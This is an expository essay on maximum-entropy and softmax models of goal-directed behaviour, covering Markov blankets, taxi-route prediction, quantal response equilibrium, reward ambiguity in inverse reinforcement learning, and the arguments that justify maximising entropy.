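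Their equations do not guarantee this independence, because they let one boundary variable respond to both sides. Suppose two mice can each push a partition between them. If the partition has moved and the left mouse did not push it, the right mouse must have. The mice are therefore not independent even when the partition's whole path is known. Ramstead and colleagues avoid this problem by having sensory states respond only to the outside and active states only to the inside. A modeller who uses these equations has to check that the real boundary divides in this way.

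### Are blankets part of the world?

Beck and Ramstead describe a 2022 objection by Bruineberg and colleagues that finding a Markov blanket requires substantial modelling decisions, and that interesting systems seem to have many blankets. Beck and Ramstead agree that having a blanket is not enough to make something an object, because every part of a system has one at every moment. They propose choosing the blankets that give the simplest description of the whole system. Their algorithm labels each part as object, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time.

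They tested the algorithm on a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that transfer momentum when they collide. In the most common solution, the moving balls were the object, the resting balls were the environment, and colliding balls briefly became the boundary. In the next most common, the resting balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Both descriptions are sensible. In a simulation of a burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as an object, but the variable for the environment tracked the flame's position better than the flame's own internal variable did.

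Beck and Ramstead do not claim that the labels have any metaphysical significance. They say that labelling something correctly minimises the observer's surprise, whereas much of the literature describes the thing itself as minimising surprise. Their position answers the objection by accepting much of it, and it brings the principle close to Dennett's view of goals. *A Matter of Time* (2026) restricts the role of blankets further. It grounds agency in measurement, control and organisational closure, in which a system's processes maintain one another. On this account, Markov blankets and active inference are ways of redescribing an agent already identified.

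### What separates a mouse from a flame?

The replies about scope make it harder to use the principle as a definition of agency. The more systems have Markov blankets, the weaker a blanket is as evidence of agency. Beck and Ramstead consider it a success that their account covers flames, whose boundary is the moving point where the fuse reaches ignition temperature. They also apply the idea of a useful label to protons. Precision also doesn't distinguish mice from flames or stones, since all are large enough to obey classical mechanics.

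Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, bases agency on entropy maximisation under constraints and admits that this minimal account "seems to rule nothing out". Kiefer therefore also requires that random physical fluctuations inside an agent help generate its behaviour. This excludes software on ordinary digital hardware, which suppresses such fluctuations, but Kiefer accepts fire as a minimal form of life. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the view of Da Costa and colleagues that agents, unlike small particles, respond deterministically.

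Another reply concerns the kind of model a system has, particularly its temporal depth, which is how far ahead it represents the consequences of possible actions. Da Costa and colleagues hold that the model determines how far ahead an agent plans. *Active Inference*, which Friston co-wrote, requires an agent's actions to follow from beliefs and preferences through a world model. It uses a similar maze to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency by altering that model and measuring empowerment. Unlike a flame, which responds to the fuel in front of it, a mouse that checks the cue seems to act on what it will be able to do next.

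The maze can test for temporal depth, but an agent that visits the cue is not necessarily planning ahead. An agent that looks only one step ahead may visit it because it values information for its own sake, as the version of expected free energy that Gottwald and Braun examine implies. An experimenter could distinguish the two by allowing only one move. A planner interested only in reward would then have no use for the cue, but an agent that values information would still visit it.

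Depth also has to be a property of the system, not just of the observer's description of it. The path-based version of the principle describes any system's most likely behaviour as minimising a total over time, including the flame's. To show that the mouse looks ahead, an experimenter could change what the cue predicts, let the mouse learn the change, and see whether the mouse's first move changes.

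## Do real agents behave as the maximum-entropy model predicts?

Nearly all the agents so far have been simulated or imaginary. The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum-entropy model on people. The researchers discarded trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403, using it to predict each trip's route from its start and destination.

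They compared it with a model that always predicts the fastest route and with one that applies the softmax rule separately at each junction. They also tried maximum margin planning, which learns road penalties that give the drivers' routes clearly lower totals than the alternatives but does not assign probabilities to routes.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the route |
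|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The two percentage columns use only each model's single most likely route. For the maximum-entropy model, this is the route with the lowest learned cost, so these columns test the costs but not the model's predictions of how often drivers choose worse routes. The log-probabilities do test those predictions, and the maximum-entropy model gives the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times the probability that the junction-by-junction model does. But both models use the softmax rule, so this comparison tests whether the rule predicts better when applied to whole routes or to individual turnings. The maximum-entropy model also covered only a limited set of reasonably good routes, which may have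 raised its probabilities.

A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), added the time of day and traffic reports and predicted 55,725 individual turns.

| Prediction | Correct turns | Average surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.4% | 0.78 |
| Drivers' past turns from the same road | 86.2% | 0.32 |
| Maximum entropy | 93.2% | 0.20 |

The maximum-entropy model beats random prediction by 0.58 nats per turn, the kind of gap that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures. But predicting from a record of past turns, with no information about destination or preferences, already beats random prediction by 0.46 nats. Comparing a goal-based model only with random prediction therefore attributes to the goal much predictive success that habit and the road layout could explain.

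The model also used one set of costs for all 25 drivers, so it treated differences between them as noise. Those differences may be large. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students how they would drive between two familiar places, at most eight preferred the same route, and 15 changed their route with the time of day or the weather.

### The softmax rule in games

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed that each player responds imperfectly to the others' actual behaviour, including their mistakes. In the most common version, called logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player i follows a softmax rule:

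π_i(a) ∝ exp(β × expected payoff of a, given the other players' policies)

All the players' policies have to satisfy this equation at once. As β grows, they approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Wolpert derives the same set of equations as an outsider's estimate of how people play. QRE assumes more as a theory of the players themselves, because each player must correctly anticipate how often the others make mistakes.

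The economist Jack Ochs ran a game in which two players each choose A or B. The first player wins 4 units if both choose A and 1 unit if both choose B, while the second wins 1 unit if the choices differ. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses A half the time, because any other frequency would let the second player win more by always making the same choice. The second player chooses A 20% of the time. The first player's larger prize for matching on A therefore does not change how often that player chooses A in equilibrium.

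Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's fitted probabilities for this game, though not the likelihood they had reported.

| Plays | Fitted β | First player chooses A: observed | QRE | Second player chooses A: observed | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.85 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 1.57 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 3.31 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% |
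| 49–52 | ∞ | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% |

For the first 48 plays, QRE correctly predicts that both players choose A more often than in the Nash equilibrium, and it fits plays 33 to 48 almost exactly. In the last four plays, A paid first players about 60% more than B on average, yet they chose it less than half the time, which QRE cannot produce with any positive β.

Estimates of β are also imprecise. Turocy simulated players who followed QRE exactly with β = 1.5. In 100 simulations of 50 plays each, the estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2.

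QRE also predicts behaviour well in some games where Nash equilibrium does not. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes a game in which a group wins a prize if anyone volunteers, but volunteering costs a quarter of the prize. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 12.5% in a group of three to 22% in a group of twelve. In an experiment, that chance fell steadily as groups grew. QRE predicts that it eventually falls towards zero, because noise gives everyone at least a small chance of volunteering.

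### What does a good fit show?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that QRE can fit any behaviour in a single game if the noise is free to vary. In QRE, as in Thurstone's theory, each player chooses the action whose payoff plus random noise is highest. They showed how to construct noise that averages zero and exactly reproduces any observed choice frequencies above zero.

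Suppose A pays 2 and B pays 1, but people choose B 90% of the time. A model can fit this by adding no noise to A's payoff and adding noise to B's that is +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1. B's noise averages zero, but nine times out of ten B seems to be worth 2.5, so people choose it. The noise in this example is independent across actions but has a different distribution for each. Haile and colleagues prove the same result for noise that has the same distribution for every action but is correlated between them.

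The theorem does not cover the softmax rule, which assumes independent noise with the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, nobody would choose B more often than A. Almost all applications make this assumption, so Goeree and colleagues consider the criticism irrelevant. However, the rule excludes more behaviour in some games than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more than cooperating, it can fit any cooperation rate below 50% by adjusting β. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that QRE therefore predicts little in this game unless experimenters also vary the payoffs.

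Goeree and colleagues also analyse a game in which two people each prefer a different outcome and both get nothing unless exactly one gives way. With the payoffs used in the experiment, each player gives way 25% of the time in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. If noise is independent and identically distributed, the rate must lie between 25% and 50%. The observed rate was 37%, and a β of 0.4 predicts about 39%. The same β also predicts a cooperation rate close to that observed in a prisoner's dilemma experiment, though they warn that there is no general reason to expect one β to fit different experiments.

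Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games while assuming the noise stays the same. Under that assumption, people should choose an action more often if it becomes more attractive and nothing else changes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, make this a condition of the theory and require better actions to be more probable. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that does not require choosing a particular noise distribution.

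Haile and colleagues cite studies with mixed results. One noise distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs in the traveller's dilemma, a bidding game. In other studies it predicted behaviour poorly across games, and the best-fitting noise varied with the size of the payoffs.

### Does β stay the same from game to game?

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested this on a much larger scale, collecting 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Participants got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn. The researchers scored each model's predictions, with 0% being no better than random and 100% being as good as a neural network trained on the same choices.

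| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Softmax with limited reasoning about the opponent and risk aversion | 82% |
| The same, with noise and depth of reasoning varying by game | 97% |

A single β for all games predicts choices fairly well, but a β that varies by game does better. With only two actions, any choice frequency that favours the better one fits some β, so letting β vary could have made the model too flexible to test. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by having a neural network predict β from the payoffs and testing the model on games it had not seen. Even so, two-action games cannot test Luce's axiom, which distinguishes the softmax rule from other rules that favour better actions.

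The model's β was lower in games that are harder to work out. People took longer over these games, and in a follow-up experiment with 500 new ones they were less sure of their choices. The correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.24. The results fit the idea that mistakes reflect the effort of deciding, but not a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence, which would give the same β in every game.

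Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, apply the maximum-entropy principle to players' joint behaviour, without assuming that the players choose independently. They limit how much each player could gain by switching away from each action, and choose the joint distribution with the highest entropy within those limits. In twelve games played by people, the model's predictions were closer to the observed play than those of logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE), as measured by KL divergence.

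This is weak evidence for the new model. In a game with two players and two actions each, the model has four adjustable limits, while the observed frequencies of the four outcomes contain only three independent numbers. Zhao and colleagues also fitted the limits to the same frequencies they used to score the model. When they constructed games between people and language models in which the two sides' choices were independent, logit QRE fitted better.

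Fitting β to a language model raises a further difficulty because these models usually pick each word with a softmax rule whose temperature the user or provider sets. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that a fitted β mixes this temperature with the model's own preferences.

### Mistakes that repeat

In the softmax model, a mistake today does not make the same mistake more likely tomorrow. But people often make mistakes for reasons that persist, such as a false belief or a habit. Suppose one driver in five wrongly believes that a bridge is closed and takes a slow detour every day, while the others always use the bridge. A softmax model fitted to all of them gives every driver a 20% chance of the detour each day. Its average surprise is 0.50 nats per day, or 5.0 over ten days. A model in which each driver has a 20% chance of the detour on the first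 day and then repeats that day's choice has an average surprise of 0.50 nats on the first day and none afterwards.

In 2022 Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan proposed a model in which the probability of each whole policy rises exponentially with its expected reward. The model updates these probabilities as a person acts, so after the person takes a detour once, policies that always take that detour become more probable. In their experiments, the model predicted people about as well as models trained to imitate human behaviour, with far less data.

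In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a different change, which makes similar movements share their probability. A person can move an arm around a cup in many nearly identical ways, and the ordinary softmax rule counts each as a separate option, as with the red and blue buses. The modified rule explained people's choices better in a user study.

People also depart from the model in how they value outcomes. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people are sensitive to risk and that their discounting is closer to hyperbolic than exponential. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. With a constant discount factor, waiting the extra day is equally worthwhile in both cases, so a softmax model would have to treat one choice as a mistake. Language models also make systematic errors, such as the detours towards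 a useless key that Arghal and colleagues found.

### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

An observer who does not know what an agent wants has to infer both its goal and how well it pursues that goal. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, it may want cheese and choose the best action, or it may hate cheese and choose the worst. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible experiment, but giving the mouse cheese would be kind only if the first is true.

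The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, although it seems absurd. It only adds a minus sign in front of the utility function and replaces "best" with "worst". Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. In Skalse and Abate's summary of the result, a program that learns the goal and the decision rule together from one stream of behaviour, favouring simple combinations, always has degenerate solutions available.

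Assuming that the agent does better than chance rules out the perversely bad mouse but not every alternative. Someone who eats sweets every evening may care more about sweets than about health, or may care more about health and give in to temptation. To decide between these, the observer needs other evidence, such as what the person says or whether they pay to keep sweets out of the house. The observer then has to assume how that evidence relates to what the person wants.

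### Which rewards fit the same behaviour?

Even if the observer knows the decision rule exactly, many rewards remain possible. For a softmax agent with discount factor γ, we can rearrange the soft Bellman equation to give the reward:

r(s,a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

The behaviour determines π but not V, so the observer can choose any value for every state, and the formula then gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. For example, raising V at a junction by 1 adds 1 to the reward for every action there and subtracts γ from the reward for every move into it, but the predicted behaviour stays the same. The observer therefore cannot tell from the mouse's behaviour whether it likes being at the junction.

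Skalse and Abate also allow the reward to depend on which state comes next, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose a lever drops cheese 80% of the time. A mouse that gets 1 when the lever works and 0 when it fails values pressing it at 0.8. So does a mouse that gets 0 when the lever works and 4 when it fails. As long as the lever stays the same, they press it equally often. If someone repairs it so that it always works, pressing becomes worth 1 to the first mouse and nothing to the second. Two rewards that fit equally well in one environment can therefore give opposite predictions in another.

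### What if the behavioural model is wrong?

Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Some errors do little harm. For instance, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not their order.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse that order. Suppose a mouse with β = 1 can have cheddar now or brie in two steps. Cheddar is worth 1 to it and brie 3, but its discount factor is 0.5, so waiting for the brie is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and it chooses cheddar 56% of the time. An observer who knows that cheddar is worth 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would conclude that brie is worth 0.75 / 0.81 = 0.93, and so that the mouse likes brie less than cheddar.

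Small errors in the assumed discount factor matter more over long delays. If the true discount factor is 0.95 and the observer assumes 0.99, the inferred value of a reward 100 steps away is too low by a factor of 62.

Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data instead of assuming it, but found significant practical difficulties. Freedman and colleagues studied observers who were mistaken about which options were available to the person they observed, and found that this mistake could sometimes be catastrophic.

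### Some goal or this goal?

How much these problems matter for MEG depends on what the observer concludes from it. A true score above zero means that the goal-based model predicts the agent's behaviour better than chance, even if the agent does not follow the softmax rule. The observer can therefore conclude that the behaviour is not random without knowing how the agent makes decisions. Systematic mistakes usually lower the score for the agent's real goal, because softmax policies then predict its behaviour less well.

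Concluding that the agent has one goal rather than another requires much more. MEG gives the same score to a utility function and its negative, and to any others that lead to the same softmax policies. Using MEG, we can also mistake errors for preferences. For the driver who believes the bridge is closed, "wants to avoid the bridge" predicts the route better than "wants to get home quickly". A search over utility functions would therefore select the wrong goal, and the more consistent the driver's mistake, the stronger the apparent evidence for that goal would be.

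An observer can claim only that a system has some goal, without choosing between these explanations. But every fixed pattern of behaviour fits some goal, so the claim is not very informative unless the observer limits the possible goals.

The taxi data include one goal that can be checked, the driver's destination. Ziebart and colleagues used the maximum-entropy model to infer it from the first part of each of 1,881 trips. After 20% of the trip, the estimate was 5.8 km from the true destination on average, compared with 7.3 km for the best alternative method. After 90%, the averages were 3.3 km and 3.7 km. They could do this because they had estimated drivers' road preferences from other trips whose destinations they knew. The data do not record the drivers' actual preferences, so the study cannot show whether drivers really disliked the roads that ranked low in those estimates.

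## What justifies the maximum-entropy principle itself?

People follow the softmax rule only approximately, so modelling them with it relies partly on the general arguments for maximising entropy. Jaynes and later authors developed those arguments for inference from any kind of incomplete information. The arguments may show how an observer should predict a mouse's behaviour without showing anything about how the mouse chooses.

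### Assuming as little as possible

*Why maximize entropy?* compares Jaynes's advice, to assume nothing beyond the known facts, to Occam's razor. Following this advice requires a measure of how much a distribution assumes. Choosing entropy because it gives the most cautious answer would be circular. Someone who measured caution by a low sum of squared probabilities would recommend the equal-steps answer for the loaded die, and could equally call it the least committed. Preferring entropy to other measures of spread therefore requires a separate reason.

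### Rules for consistent inference

John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to supply that reason in 1980 by listing conditions for a consistent method of inference. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, give them in this form:

- The method gives only one answer.
- Relabelling the outcomes makes no difference.
- Treating separate groups of outcomes one at a time, with conditional probabilities, gives the same answer as treating them all together.
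- Given independent facts about independent systems, treating the systems separately gives the same answer as treating them jointly.
- With no information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Shore and Johnson concluded that the only method that meets such conditions is maximising entropy or, if the default distribution is not uniform, minimising KL divergence from that default. Their original axioms were not quite enough when the number of outcomes is finite. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, added that an estimate should stay the same if new information is consistent with it. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argues that in a narrow setting a single principle of common sense leads to the same method.

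Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, objected that the uniqueness proofs either contain errors or assume too much. The reasonable conditions, he found, also allow a family of other rules. In Jizba and Korbel's statement of the result, an observer may maximise

(Σ p(x)^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any positive q. Ordinary entropy corresponds to the limit as q approaches 1.

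To see what q changes, suppose two mice in separate rooms each find their cheese 80% of the time. The observer doesn't know whether they tend to fail on the same trials.

| q | Both succeed | Only the first succeeds | Only the second succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

In every row, each mouse succeeds 80% of the time, but the mice are independent only when q = 1. Jizba and Korbel trace the disagreement to a step in Shore and Johnson's proof that assumes the joint distribution is a product whenever the facts about the two systems are independent. They point out that having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none.

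Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025) show in *Generalized Maximum Entropy* that the stronger assumption implies that the number of typical configurations grows exponentially with the size of the system. They recommend other values of q for strongly correlated systems in which the number does not grow exponentially. For example, if every animal in a herd copies the leader's choice between two paths, the herd has only two configurations, regardless of its size.

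But an observer who uses a value of q other than 1 for the two mice assumes something about how their failures are related. With q = 2, the observer is certain, without any evidence, that the mice never fail together. An observer who knew that the animals in a herd copy each other could add that as a constraint and keep q = 1. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (Caticha, 2021) makes the special role of independence in science an explicit requirement of the method. This preference seems sensible for an observer, but logical consistency alone does not require it.

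*Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes a further axiom, that a uniform distribution must provide no evidence about q. Within Uffink's family, only the Rényi entropies satisfy this axiom, and they are the logarithms of the expression above. The axiom doesn't determine q, and taking the logarithm doesn't change which distribution has the highest entropy.

None of these axioms restricts what the mice do. If thunder distracts both mice, they will often fail together, and the observer will be wrong to prefer independence.

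### Guarding against the worst case

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) treats prediction as a game. The observer assigns a probability to each action, then incurs a log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they assigned to the action that occurs. The observer knows which policies are possible but not which one the agent follows, and wants to minimise their worst-case expected loss. Flemming Topsøe had shown in 1979 that the maximum-entropy forecast achieves this.

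We can check the result with the agent that averages 1.5 from actions worth 0, 1 and 2. For any forecast, the expected loss changes linearly as the probability of the action worth 0 rises from 0 to 0.25. The loss is therefore always highest at one end of that range, where the agent either never takes the action worth 0 or never takes the action worth 1.

| Forecast for 0, 1 and 2 | Loss if the agent never takes 0 | Loss if the agent never takes 1 | Worst case |
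|---|---|---|---|
| 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 (softmax) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.125, 0.250, 0.625 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Uniform | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | ∞ | ∞ |

No forecast can guarantee less than 0.90, because the agent might be following the softmax policy, which has an entropy of 0.90.

The answer depends on the observer's loss function. Grünwald and Dawid prove, under broad conditions, that every loss function has its own entropy and that maximising this entropy gives the best worst-case decision. For the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, the entropy is the Tsallis entropy with q = 2, so the best forecast is again 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583. If the observer only has to guess the action and loses 1 for a wrong guess, the entropy is 1 minus the highest probability, and the distribution 0, 0.5 and 0.5 maximises it. Log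 loss suits someone compressing data or repeatedly betting a share of their money, but other observers may have no reason to use it.

An observer can also reject the focus on the worst case. Someone who thinks few agents avoid the middle action has little reason to guard against one that does. Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge that worst-case methods have problems, and they neither recommend nor criticise maximising entropy.

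The game does apply to an agent with a real opponent. Suppose a mouse must average 1.5 units of food while a cat tries to guess its next action, catching it whenever the guess is correct. The mouse is safest if it minimises the probability of its most likely action, so it should take the best and middle actions half the time each. This maximises an entropy, but not the one that leads to softmax. The mouse would have a reason to follow the softmax rule only if the cat's success depended on log loss.

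### Selecting from random behaviour

The maximum-entropy distribution can also arise from counting. Suppose a mouse chooses four times at random among the actions worth 0, 1 and 2. Of the 81 possible runs, ten average 1.5. The first choice is worth 2 in six of those ten, 1 in three and 0 in one. The next table gives the same calculation for longer runs.

| Choices in the run | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 2 |
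|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.285 | 0.607 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.276 | 0.612 |
| No limit | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |

The last row is the softmax policy. This is an example of a conditional limit theorem, which *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* explains with Sanov's theorem. The probability that n random draws from a distribution P have frequencies close to Q shrinks roughly as exp(−n × KL(Q‖P)). If P is uniform, the frequencies with the highest entropy are by far the most common among those that meet the constraint. Among runs of 100 choices that average 1.5, those with 11, 28 and 61 choices of the three actions are about 6 × 10¹³ times as numerous as those with 25, 0 and 75.

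This argument needs no premise about caution or consistency, but it describes only the choices in the selected runs. If the mouse chooses at random, it will take each action next with probability 1/3, however well the last 20 choices turned out. Similarly, a die known to be fair will still land on six with probability 1/6 after a run of throws averaging 4.5. Jaynes's answer for the next throw makes sense only if the die may be loaded.

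Selection can affect future behaviour if it acts on lasting policies. For example, many mice might each be born with fixed responses to 1,000 situations, each response set independently at random. If only mice whose responses average 1.5 survive, the frequencies of each survivor's responses across situations will almost certainly be close to softmax, even though it always responds the same way to a given situation. β would then be a fact about the survivors, regardless of what an observer knew.

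Real selection is unlikely to meet the conditions for this result:

- The responses must vary independently. A change in one gene or one weight of a neural network usually affects many of them.
- Each response must add its own separate amount to the score. In a maze, a wrong turn at the first junction can make the later responses irrelevant.
- Selection must keep policies according to their average score alone, from a fresh random supply. Evolution and training instead modify earlier policies, which makes some new policies easier to reach than others.
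- There must be many responses, so the initial supply has to be enormous. Even with 20, only about one random policy in 400 averages exactly 1.5.

The result also depends on what varies at random. Suppose each mouse instead has a single random policy for the three actions, and every set of three probabilities is equally likely. Among the mice that average 1.5, the probability of the worst action is then spread evenly between 0 and 0.25. Its average is 0.125, so these mice as a group take the three actions with probabilities 0.125, 0.250 and 0.625. Adding more mice doesn't bring these figures closer to softmax.

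### Which facts, and which default?

Every use of the principle needs a reference distribution and a list of constraints. Suppose a mouse chooses among five routes. Two lead to cheese and are 2 and 6 steps long. The other three are empty, each 6 steps long. An observer who knows only that the mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time expects an average journey of 4.4 steps. The observer then learns that the average is 3.2.

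| Route | Success rate only | Success rate and path length |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese, 2 steps | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Cheese, 6 steps | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Each empty route, 6 steps | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Without a constraint on path length, a route with cheese seems six times as attractive to the mouse as one without. With that constraint added, the mouse is only 1.5 times as likely to take the long route to the cheese as an empty route of the same length, so most of its apparent preference for cheese was a preference for short routes.

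The default matters as well. The observer might count the three empty routes as a single option, "no cheese", and give it the same initial weight as each cheese route. The total probability of the empty routes is still 0.20 in both columns, so no record from this maze can show which default is better. But the defaults lead to different predictions for a new maze with one cheese route and one empty route of equal length:

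| Probability of choosing the cheese | Three empty options | One empty option |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate only | 86% | 67% |
| Success rate and path length | 60% | 33% |

In the last case, the observer concludes that the mouse prefers to avoid cheese. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that maximum entropy has the same weakness as the principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour one over another. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as it does with duplicated replies.

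Jaynes advised looking for a missing constraint when predictions fail. Here, the surprisingly short journeys would prompt the observer to add path length. But this advice includes no rule for when to stop adding constraints. Shalizi points out in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* that constraining every frequency in the data just reproduces the data. Leaving some out amounts to assuming that they don't matter, much as an observer who measures goal-directedness has to choose the target variables.

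Even the rule that the model's average must equal the observed one needs a defence. If a mouse found the cheese in its only trial, the rule sets the model's success rate to 100% and makes β infinite. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) notes that data can be turned into constraints in various other ways, and finds Jaynes's argument for the usual one unsatisfactory. For instance, an observer who has seen 16 successes in 20 trials could require only that the success rate lie within two standard errors of 80%. The highest-entropy policy in that range succeeds 62% of the time.

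### Does it conflict with Bayes' rule?

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximising entropy can conflict with the ordinary laws of probability. We can make a simple version of their argument using the three-action agent.

1. Before learning how well the agent does, the observer gives each action a probability of 1/3.
2. The observer expects to learn the agent's average and will then adopt the softmax policy that fits it.
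3. That policy gives the middle action a probability of x/(1 + x + x²), with x = exp(β). This is less than 1/3 unless x is 1.
4. By the laws of probability, the observer's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later.
5. All the later probabilities are at most 1/3, so they can average 1/3 only if the observer is already certain that the agent will do exactly as well as chance.

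Suppose the observer expects to learn that the average is either 0.5 or 1.5. In either case, the middle action will then have a probability of 0.268. An observer who bets at the maximum-entropy probabilities would now pay 0.333 for a ticket worth 1 if the agent takes the middle action, and would later sell it for 0.268, so the observer is certain to lose money even before learning the average.

Caticha presents maximum entropy and Bayes' rule as special cases of one method, which chooses the distribution that fits the new information with the smallest KL divergence from the previous distribution. The two agree when the observer learns that an event has occurred. If the observer learns that the agent did not take the worst action, both give each of the other two actions a probability of 1/2. Friedman and Shimony's conflict arises when the observer learns an average. A defender can reply that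 Bayes' rule does not apply to a statement about the agent's average, because the statement is not an event to which the observer had assigned a probability.

This reply is hard to use with agents, because observers usually learn averages from records of behaviour, and a record is an event. A Bayesian can assign probabilities to policies in advance and update on the record. If every policy is equally likely beforehand and a long record averages 1.5, the forecast is 0.125, 0.250 and 0.625, the same as for the group of surviving mice. The difference from softmax is small here but does not disappear as the record grows. *On an objective basis for the maximum entropy principle* uses results from information theory to defend the maximum-entropy answer to another example against a Bayesian alternative. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* shows that whether the two methods conflict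 depends on how the observer turns data into constraints.

### Why it works in physics

The principle's greatest success is in physics, but Shalizi attributes this to special circumstances rather than a general logic of inference. Boltzmann assumed that when a small system exchanges energy with a much larger environment and their total energy is fixed, all detailed states of the two together are equally likely. The more energy the small system has, the less is left for the environment, and the fewer states the environment can be in. For small amounts of energy, the logarithm of the number of environment states falls almost linearly with the small system's energy, so the probability of each state of the small system falls exponentially with its energy.

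The selected runs work in the same way, with one choice as the small system and the other 19 as its environment. In a gas, the environment may contain 10²³ molecules, and physicists can measure only a few totals. Someone studying a mouse has far fewer choices to work with but can usually record each one, so reducing the record to an average discards evidence.

In *Generalized Stat Mech: The Boltzmann Approach* (2024), David Lorell and John Wentworth tried to restate statistical mechanics in a form that might apply outside physics. They suspected that it should reveal a lot about agency, but found most existing attempts to connect the two shallow. Their version defines the entropy of a coarse state as the logarithm of the number of detailed states it covers. It also assumes reversible dynamics, so two different detailed states never turn into the same one. If a coarse state that covers 1,000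 detailed states reliably leads to another coarse state, the second must cover at least 1,000. Entropy therefore cannot fall in any change that is predictable at the coarse level.

This derivation doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, and it could apply to any reversible system. But a mouse's position does not behave reversibly. If a mouse reaches the cheese from any of 100 starting squares, 100 possible positions become one. The physical differences between those journeys must remain somewhere else, perhaps in the mouse's memory or in heat, so the theorem applies only to a description that includes them. Applied to that description, the theorem limits what any mouse can do, but it does not imply that the mouse's mistakes follow the softmax rule.

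### A method for observers or a fact about agents?

The arguments from caution, consistency and the worst case apply whatever the mouse is like, so they cannot be evidence about it. They can support a method of prediction, however. The worst-case argument suits maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) particularly well, because MEG scores predictions by their log-probability, and each softmax policy in its family has the smallest worst-case loss of any prediction about agents with the same expected utility. An observer who accepts this score, the default and utility as the only constraint therefore has a good reason to predict with softmax policies, even if no real agent follows one.

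The counting argument could establish a fact about agents only where some process selects policies in the required way. An experimenter could test this by training many agents separately and comparing those with the same average score. If policies are selected that way, a single value of β should fit both the agents' minor mistakes and their serious ones, and a mistake in one situation should not make a similar mistake in another more likely.
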